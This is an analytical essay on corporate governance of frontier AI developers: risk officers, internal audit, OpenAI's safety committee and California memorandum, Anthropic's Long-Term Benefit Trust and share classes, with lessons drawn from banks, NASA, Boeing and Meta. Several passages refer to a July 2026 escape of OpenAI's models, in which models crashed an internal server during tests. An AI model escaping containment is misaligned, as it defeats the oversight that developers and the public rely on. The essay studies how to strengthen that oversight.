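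Schuett concedes that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and added weeks or months. He argues that rushing can be expensive too, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were punishing a bad product, and that kind of market pressure does much less to prevent harm to third parties.

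He also concedes that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside checks as well. The auditors also have to be skilled, but few people know both auditing and AI, and there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer.

Auditors also have no say over a release, because their job is to check whether the process works. If the rules let a chief executive override the reviewers, even a flawless audit will only confirm that the override followed the rules.

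Schuett doesn't expect companies to adopt internal audit widely unless the law requires it. Europe's code of practice has since moved toward requiring it. Under the code, developers should say who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance to the board, for example a head of internal audit.

### Current practice at AI companies

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a risk function is its Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that advises on releases such as Astra's. Its rules come from the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI began to rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership also provides the resources to carry out the framework and can decide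 without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's words. The group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

A chief executive who wanted a compliant group could get one without dismissing anyone, by not reappointing the most awkward members. There is no public sign that this has happened, and yearly terms also have a legitimate purpose in bringing in people with fresh knowledge. But OpenAI didn't name the members when it published these rules, so an outsider would find it hard to notice if members were being replaced for this reason.

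The group's role in the newer process is also a little vague. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group, so a model could move into internal deployment without the group's review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on the rules for this.

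The advisory group relies on others to do the assessment. OpenAI created a preparedness team in October 2023 to study catastrophic risks, and by December 2025 it was advertising for a head of preparedness to work within its Safety Systems organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the escape, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the change was part of a drive to concentrate on the main business, and the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

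OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its AI risk team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree that different people are responsible for the separate risks.

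Someone also has to assess the risks together. Specialists who work close to the models know more about them, and a head of safety can put their findings together. But some dangers appear only when capabilities combine. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model able both to hack well and to work for long periods without direction could get past the safeguards against every other risk. If nobody below the head of safety has the job of looking for such combinations, finding them depends heavily on how much time one executive has.

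Anthropic comes closer to having a chief risk officer. The May 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and the officer told the board about serious breaches. This is a stronger position than an adviser's. In October 2024, however, Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, who as chief science officer was also one of the people in charge of building the models. Colleagues can't easily push a co-founder aside, which gave him more authority than a hired risk officer would have. But he also had a founder's shares and a scientist's hopes for the research, which a reviewer ideally wouldn't have.

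Anthropic has since added checks from outside management. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. The board and the trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the model adding little to existing risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and includes Claude's review of one of the company's main risk assessments. Claude may catch mistakes that tired people miss, but its approval doesn't make the assessment more independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own product and belongs to the family of models being assessed.

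Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft described their arrangements in frameworks that they published or revised in 2025. Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. Meta left the release decision to a leadership team, after research and product staff reviewed the remaining risk. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the decision, and the company's existing internal auditors could examine the process. A council can draw on more knowledge than a single officer, but it can also spread responsibility so widely that no member feels obliged to refuse a release. This is more likely if some members have products to launch.

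### What companies have put in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. The median score was 18%.

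| Company | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

The median score among the 12 companies for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it, and the other eight scored lower. Seven of the 12 scored 0% for internal audit. Many frameworks were also unclear about who had the final say.

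Companies could close these gaps quickly. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point of governance would score 75%, well above what it would score by doing the same for identifying, analysing or treating risks. Setting up a reporting line requires no new research, whereas estimating the probability that a model will help a terrorist is still an unsolved research problem.

The scores are based on documents, though, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company that breaks its promises can score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Large listed companies usually have internal auditors even if their AI policies don't mention them, although those auditors may never look at a model. The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Meta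 came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a rating that looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The scores also have smaller problems. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The scores fairly indicate what outsiders could hold a company to at the time, but they are a poor guide to whether its reviewers can stop a launch.

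### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer some evidence on whether a strong risk officer changes what a company does. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index that measured how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the company's five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. An experienced and active risk committee on the board also raised the score.

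Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

It is hard to tell whether powerful risk officers make banks take less risk, because a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture between banks. But this doesn't separate the officer's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets in the same year, the drop in risk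 from the sale will look like the officer's doing.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. But banks choose their own reporting lines, so the reporting line may not have caused the difference.

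These results make it likely that a risk officer's seniority, pay and access to the board help, but they probably help less at AI companies than at banks. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on bad loans, while one at an AI company has to argue from sparse evidence. A bank's collapse also hurts its own shareholders, whereas the harms from AI may fall mostly on people outside the company.

### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

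NASA reformed its safety organisation twice, each time after a Space Shuttle crew died. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew the advice. The next day a seal failed and seven people died.

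No safety officer took part in the discussion about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that, at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. It recommended a safety office at headquarters whose head would report to NASA's administrator, and NASA set one up.

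This solved the problem only on the organisation chart. Safety staff at the NASA centres still depended on the Shuttle programme for money, and the programme could still waive its own technical requirements. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, managers turned them down, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

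The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements, rule on every waiver and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually divided this authority among engineering, safety and medical officials, whose funding comes from outside the programmes they check. If one of them can't resolve an objection with a programme, the dispute moves up the hierarchy, to the administrator if necessary.

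In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam damage. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them and explained why in public. The two officials chose not to appeal, since the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. That doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected, who had decided and why, which had not been true of the decision to launch Challenger.

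The flight record cannot show whether the reforms after Columbia made the Shuttle safer. NASA flew it 22 more times without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was already about two in three. The Challenger and Columbia investigations are stronger evidence, because they found similar weaknesses 17 years apart. The reform after Challenger changed whom the head of safety reported to but left much of the funding under the same control.

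### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Some reviewers act for a regulator but are paid by the company under review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to engineers at the manufacturers. From 2009 it authorised Boeing itself to do this work, and Boeing's managers then selected and supervised the engineers who certified its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

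Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the 737 MAX as a modest update of an older aircraft. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training. The MAX also had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. One of the engineers acting for the FAA agreed that Boeing could treat it as an extension of an existing system. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

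A committee of the US House of Representatives, which published its investigation in 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifying engineers who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many certifications were wrong, but it gave Boeing a warning about pressure on its reviewers two years before the first crash.

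An expert committee appointed by the US transport department found in 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating certification was sound overall and had helped to make flying very safe. The FAA would need far more staff to do without it. Congress kept delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, but gave the FAA a say in choosing the people who do the certifying and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

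Boeing reorganised too, and in 2024 an expert panel requested by Congress examined the result. The panel found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation than before, but some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs. A certifying engineer could therefore have a new supervisor, legal protection and a clear duty to the FAA, and still have good reason to worry about the next layoffs. An AI company whose staff certified its models for a government would face the same problem, and would do well to start by addressing pay.

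### Warning signs on an organisation chart

Someone judging an AI company from outside may have little more than a chart and a published policy. Several faults are visible even there.

| What the chart shows | What can go wrong | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One person in charge of both building models and judging their risks | They have to refuse their own work | Who signs instead when their model is under review? |
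| A head of risk below a research or product executive, with no line to the board | Objections stop at that executive | When did the head of risk last meet directors alone? |
| Risk specialists in several teams, with nobody responsible for the total | Every report looks acceptable and the combination isn't | Who signs a single statement of overall risk? |
| A review council that includes the heads of products or sales | Members with launch targets outvote the others | Can a minority take the dispute higher? |
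| A review group that only advises | An objection has no effect | How many recommendations did leadership reject last year, and did it give written reasons? |
| Internal audit under the finance chief | Auditors examine the accounts and never a model | Which safety tests has internal audit examined? |

A small company may show one or two of these signs simply because it has few senior people. The same signs are more worrying in a company with thousands of employees, which can afford a separate risk officer.

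Most organization charts show who reports to whom but not who sets the reviewers' bonuses, allocates their computing power or would choose which of them to lay off, so an outsider should ask about these too. If an executive with a launch target makes these decisions, a reporting line to the board is unlikely to offset that executive's influence.

Comparing organization charts from different dates also helps. If a review team moves down a level, loses its budget or disappears soon after raising an unwelcome objection, that is a worse sign than most of the faults in the table. The company may have had a good reason for the change, and it should be able to say what it was.

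## Giving a board, foundation or trust the power to stop a release

A reviewer who can take an objection to the top of a company still needs someone there who is willing to act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body outside management whose members are supposed to put the public ahead of revenue. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a particular model, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly indirectly, by electing most of the directors who could stop a release.

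### Choices in designing the body

A body that can only advise has little more power than an advisory group inside the company. A body that can delay a release for a fixed time, say 30 days, can ask for more tests, and a mistaken delay sets the company back by a month. A veto has no end date, so it works better against a company that would wait out a delay. But a mistaken veto does more damage, and members who fear that damage may never use it.

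What happens when the body does nothing also matters. If a launch needs the body's consent, overworked members hold it up. If a launch goes ahead unless they object, overworked members let everything through, and managers can avoid an objection by telling them about the launch late.

Members are only as independent as the people who can replace them. If the commercial board picks them, a member who blocks a launch may not get another term. A body that picks its own successors avoids this, but nobody can easily correct it if it goes wrong. Members also shouldn't own shares in the company or, ideally, run one of its large customers.

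Members of a body that can stop a release learn a great deal about the company if they also sit on its commercial board, but that board's meetings are mostly about revenue and growth. If they stay off the board, they hear less about these concerns but may see only the information managers choose to send them.

If a company can rewrite the body's powers in the week before a launch, it can undo all these protections, so the designer also has to decide who must consent to any change.

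### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later ran its business through a subsidiary. In 2025 it wanted to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both states, the non-profit kept control. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains the detailed terms, and made largely parallel commitments to Delaware.

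Clause 2 gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Clause 8 requires those directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance those interests with their company's mission. An OpenAI director who voted to launch an unsafe model because a rival was taking customers would therefore violate the company's charter.

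This rule is unusually strict, but it is hard to enforce because a director can justify most commercial decisions in terms of the mission. The director might sincerely argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful rival, or that safety research needs the revenue from the next launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, also points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

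Clauses 9 and 11 set out the committee's powers. Under clause 11, it can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI writes those thresholds, so a committee that could only enforce them would become weaker whenever the company loosened them.

Under Clause 9, the committee is to get "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the company and the foundation. OpenAI has to give the contract to California but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves launch decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, which suggests that launches go ahead unless the committee objects.

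Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may still attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get. This is a sensible way to combine distance from the company with access to its information, although the chair still learns only what managers tell the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, has held the post since before the restructuring.

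One such director among many would be rather isolated, so clause 14 gave the foundation a year to have at least one more director who was not on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, OpenAI had not named one, and everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, who observes the company's board without a vote, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

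This overlap weakens the committee in a way the agreements don't address. The memorandum contains no limit on replacing the chair or the other members. If the foundation's board can replace them, most of the people who could remove a stubborn member are also responsible for OpenAI's commercial success.

The foundation itself has a large financial interest in the company. It owns 26%, a stake worth close to $200 billion, so if holding back a release lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion. The directors would not lose any of this money personally, but it would otherwise pay for medical research and other charitable work, and a conscientious director might find that loss harder to ignore than the loss of a bonus.

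OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or gives up its control over the choice of directors. These notice requirements don't let California block a change. But OpenAI promised in clause 11 of the memorandum that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, and under clause 27 the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. California could therefore argue in court that stripping the committee of its powers broke the agreement, though whether it did so would depend on who was attorney general at the time.

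### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's case against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This shows that the committee has some influence, but it is hard to know how much. Kolter's evidence, as Not For Private Gain reports it, does not include which models the committee delayed, when or why. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

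Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments in the two agreements and judged how far OpenAI had kept each one:

| Judgement | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 |

Outsiders cannot verify the largest group of commitments, which includes the committee's approval right and the chair's access to meetings.

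The evidence for the three possible breaches varies in strength. Not For Private Gain suspects that directors have not put the mission first on safety, and cites the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The escape is weak evidence of a breach, because accidents can result from ignorance or bad judgement as well as greed. The complaint about directors' independence is more specific. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. But Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so under a narrow definition of independence, the company still has the majority of independent directors it promised.

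For anyone designing a similar body, the most useful complaint is that the committee's members are part-time directors with no apparent staff to help them oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone for this work. Under clause 13, the company must lend the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the foundation has to ask for them. If the two disagree, the foundation's board makes the final decision. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grant-making organisation.

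The July escape shows why part-time members need such help. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Employees made these decisions within days, about models that nobody was yet proposing to release. A committee that meets before launches wouldn't have reviewed those decisions in time. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if told. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told it. A rule that staff must report every containment failure to the committee within, say, 24 hours would take very little effort.

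### Anthropic's trust and its share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and none of them has a financial interest in the company (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the original design). Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, describes five classes of stock:

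| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

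Only class A and class N shares carry a right to profits. The trustees hold neither, so they have no financial stake in whether a release goes ahead or is stopped.

Anthropic's trustees have mostly indirect power over any particular model. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a board vote and instruct the chief executive, and the model could easily be released before they had done so.

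The exception is in Anthropic's safety framework, which requires the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the model adding little to existing risk. This gives the trust a real veto, but it comes from a company policy that Anthropic has already rewritten several times.

The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releases in general. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had not seen any explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board. Without one, releases needn't go to the board's safety and risk committee either. A Reuters report carried by KSL names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has plenty of experience with products that can kill people if released too early. But neither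 member comes from AI research, so they will need expert advice from someone other than the managers who want to launch.

Anthropic's directors also work under a looser rule than OpenAI's. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The prospectus cover includes no exception for safety. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A director who allowed a risky release for revenue could claim to have struck the balance the law requires.

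### The seventh seat

How much the trust controls depends on a single board seat, and published accounts of that seat differ. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter from October, describes the board before the share sale. Stokel-Walker and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describe the board at the time of the sale, as does HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited version of an Associated Press story and the least reliable of the four.

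| Account | Seats the trust fills | Other seats |
|---|---|---|
| loops, before the sale | Four, one of them vacant | Two for common shareholders and one for preferred shareholders |
| Stokel-Walker and NPR | Four | Three, which the founders effectively control |
| HeadTopics | Three outright, and a nomination for the seventh | Three, elected by shareholders including the founders |
| Anthropic, cover of the prospectus | "A majority" | The rest, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |

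According to HeadTopics, nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Reuters confirms part of this, reporting that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee.

The accounts can all be true if the seventh director formally belongs to the trust's group. The trust then elects four of the seven directors, a majority, but freely chooses only three. The founders also choose three, and the two sides have to agree on the last. In a dispute about a release, the deciding vote would then belong to someone acceptable to the founders, so the trust would have a good deal less control than "a majority of the board" suggests. This could still work well, since a director whom both sides trust may judge a hard case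 more fairly than one loyal to either side.

A vacant seat could also remove the trust's majority on the board. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, left in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The remaining six directors could have split three against three, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would usually have broken the tie. If the new charter keeps that rule, the founders could win a disputed vote by failing to agree on a seventh director. Anyone copying this design should give the tie-breaking vote to someone else, or let the trust fill a vacant seat alone after a month or two.

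The trust has been slow before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier reading of the charter, criticized the trust for not having replaced two trustees months after they left. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they can avoid such delays.

### Ways round the trust

Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust. According to NPR, this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block abolition, so the trust is fairly well protected as long as at least one of them believes in it.

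The shareholder vote may protect the trust less. If the founders' own 50.1% counts towards the majority, the seven founders can reach it by themselves if they agree. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described the same alliance to NPR, imagining that the two groups join forces to neutralise the trust's control in a dispute over delaying a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests.

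Anthropic's founders and employees would have money at stake in a decision to hold back a release. NPR reports that each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees own an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If holding back a release lowered the share price by 1%, each founder would lose more than $200 million and the average employee about $440,000. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so their personal loss would be smaller, but most employees have made no such promise.

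Ending the trust over one release would also be slow and public, and it would damage the reputation for safety that helps Anthropic attract customers. The founders might gain more from just being able to end it, if that makes trustees more selective about when to oppose the company. Critics have worried about this for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

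Ordinary changes to the charter are harder. Before the share sale, converting the trust's share into common stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of stock, according to loops. But in early October the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that the trust appears to be party to. Either could have limited which directors the trust may choose, and outsiders could not check.

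The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the founders' 50.1% voting share was absent from the first draft, was added later, and has no expiry date. Financial Express reports that each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

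The share protects Anthropic from outside investors, who can't vote out managers who hold models back. But it can't protect the company from its founders, who are among its largest shareholders and run it day to day. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. Until then, the trust is strongest when at least some of them agree with it.

### OpenAI in November 2023

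The alliance that Tallarita describes has a precedent. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Nobody seriously doubted that it had the legal power to dismiss him.

OpenAI's board had to take Altman back within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and several venture capital firms pressed for his return, as did OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity in the company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had left, the board would have kept control of a company with too few staff to build anything. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

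People still disagree about what caused the crisis. Fortune reported that the board acted partly over safety, but an independent review later concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. If the review is right, the crisis shows that investors and staff could overturn a decision the board was entitled to make, but not that they overturned a safety decision.

The employees' motives are just as uncertain. Many stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, but they may have objected for other reasons. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them very little explanation for removing him as chief executive. The board might have fared better if it had prepared its reasons, told senior staff early and had a credible successor ready.

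Dismissing a chief executive is also much more drastic than delaying a model. Employees who would resign over a dismissal are unlikely to resign over six more weeks of testing. Kolter's committee obtained its two delays at the same company, less than three years after the crisis, and he knew of no resistance to them. So a body that can order a hold is more likely to be obeyed than one that can only change the leadership.

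Anthropic's design has this weakness. TIME reported that after the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, which may well make a sudden crisis less likely. But outside the one case in the safety framework, it also has no lesser power over a release, so it might have to choose between accepting a launch and trying to remake the board.

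### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has the longest experience with a company-made body that can overrule management. Its Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020 and decides whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove specific posts or leave them up. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million at the start and more since, so the company can't cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member ruled.

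The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law, but its policy recommendations are only advisory. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it was indefinite, and Facebook then limited it to two years. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board, which criticised the haste but couldn't reverse the changes.

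Meta could easily obey the board on single posts because hardly any of them affects its revenue. A frontier release may be worth billions of dollars, so Meta's good record on posts is weak evidence of how a company would react to a veto on its main product. The larger policy change, over which the board had no power, is probably the better comparison. AI companies could still copy the prepaid budget and the rule on removal, since both work for decisions of any size.

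### Protecting overseers from removal

Under OpenAI's arrangement, a committee member who blocks a launch may lose the seat. One proposal for closing this gap is to copy the protection that the US Congress gave the heads of some independent agencies. The 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These grounds are meant to keep the president from removing a commissioner over a disagreement.

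Presidents have challenged these protections by arguing that the constitution gives them control of the executive branch. No equivalent argument applies to a private company, and under Delaware company law, shareholders usually need cause to remove directors who serve staggered terms. Anthropic plans to move to staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, according to Reuters.

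Long terms matter as much as the grounds for removal, because restricting those grounds doesn't protect a member who must be reappointed every year. A non-renewable term of five or six years would remove most of the pressure to please whoever makes the appointments. But some members' knowledge of AI would go out of date before their terms ended, so they would need good technical staff.

The main objection is that nobody can stop protected overseers from doing harm. Fortune gives the example of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept its independent board after it was sold to Unilever. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted at Unilever's expense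 and "couldn't easily be removed". He called the arrangement ill-considered and assumed that nobody would ever copy it. In Fortune's view, OpenAI had the same structure and the same problem before its restructuring in 2025.

Fried's objection is strongest against a body with a wide mandate. The Ben & Jerry's board guarded a social mission, which could cover almost any political question. A committee that can only delay a release until the company meets stated safety conditions has far less room to pursue its members' private causes. The Ben & Jerry's board also failed to stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business to a local company in 2022, despite objecting to the sale. An owner can get around members it cannot dismiss if it is free to move the decision elsewhere.

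An AI company could reasonably protect only the members who can stop a release, and only from removal over their decisions. OpenAI's committee could gain this protection through an amendment to the memorandum with California. The foundation's board would have to send the attorney general its written grounds for removing a member. The member would keep the seat, and the vote on any pending release, until someone outside both boards had checked those grounds. This would delay the removal of a negligent member by a few weeks, by which time the committee would have decided on the launch.

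## Writing the procedure by which a review body decides

Reviewers who cannot be fired for a decision may still make the wrong one if managers choose when they meet, what they read and how long they have. Rules of procedure settle those points before anyone has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

### What starts a review

A review can start on a fixed date, at an event such as staff first using a model, or when a test finds a dangerous ability. Anthropic combines these triggers in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal deployment could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

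Those 30 days start when the company reaches the conclusion, not when employees begin to use the model. A company that is slow to reach it gets more time, and the model may do weeks of work in the meantime. OpenAI's rule requiring a safety review before each step, including internal deployment, is better in this respect because anyone in the company can tell when a step happens. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using the model internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

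Reviewing more often can lower the quality of each review. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

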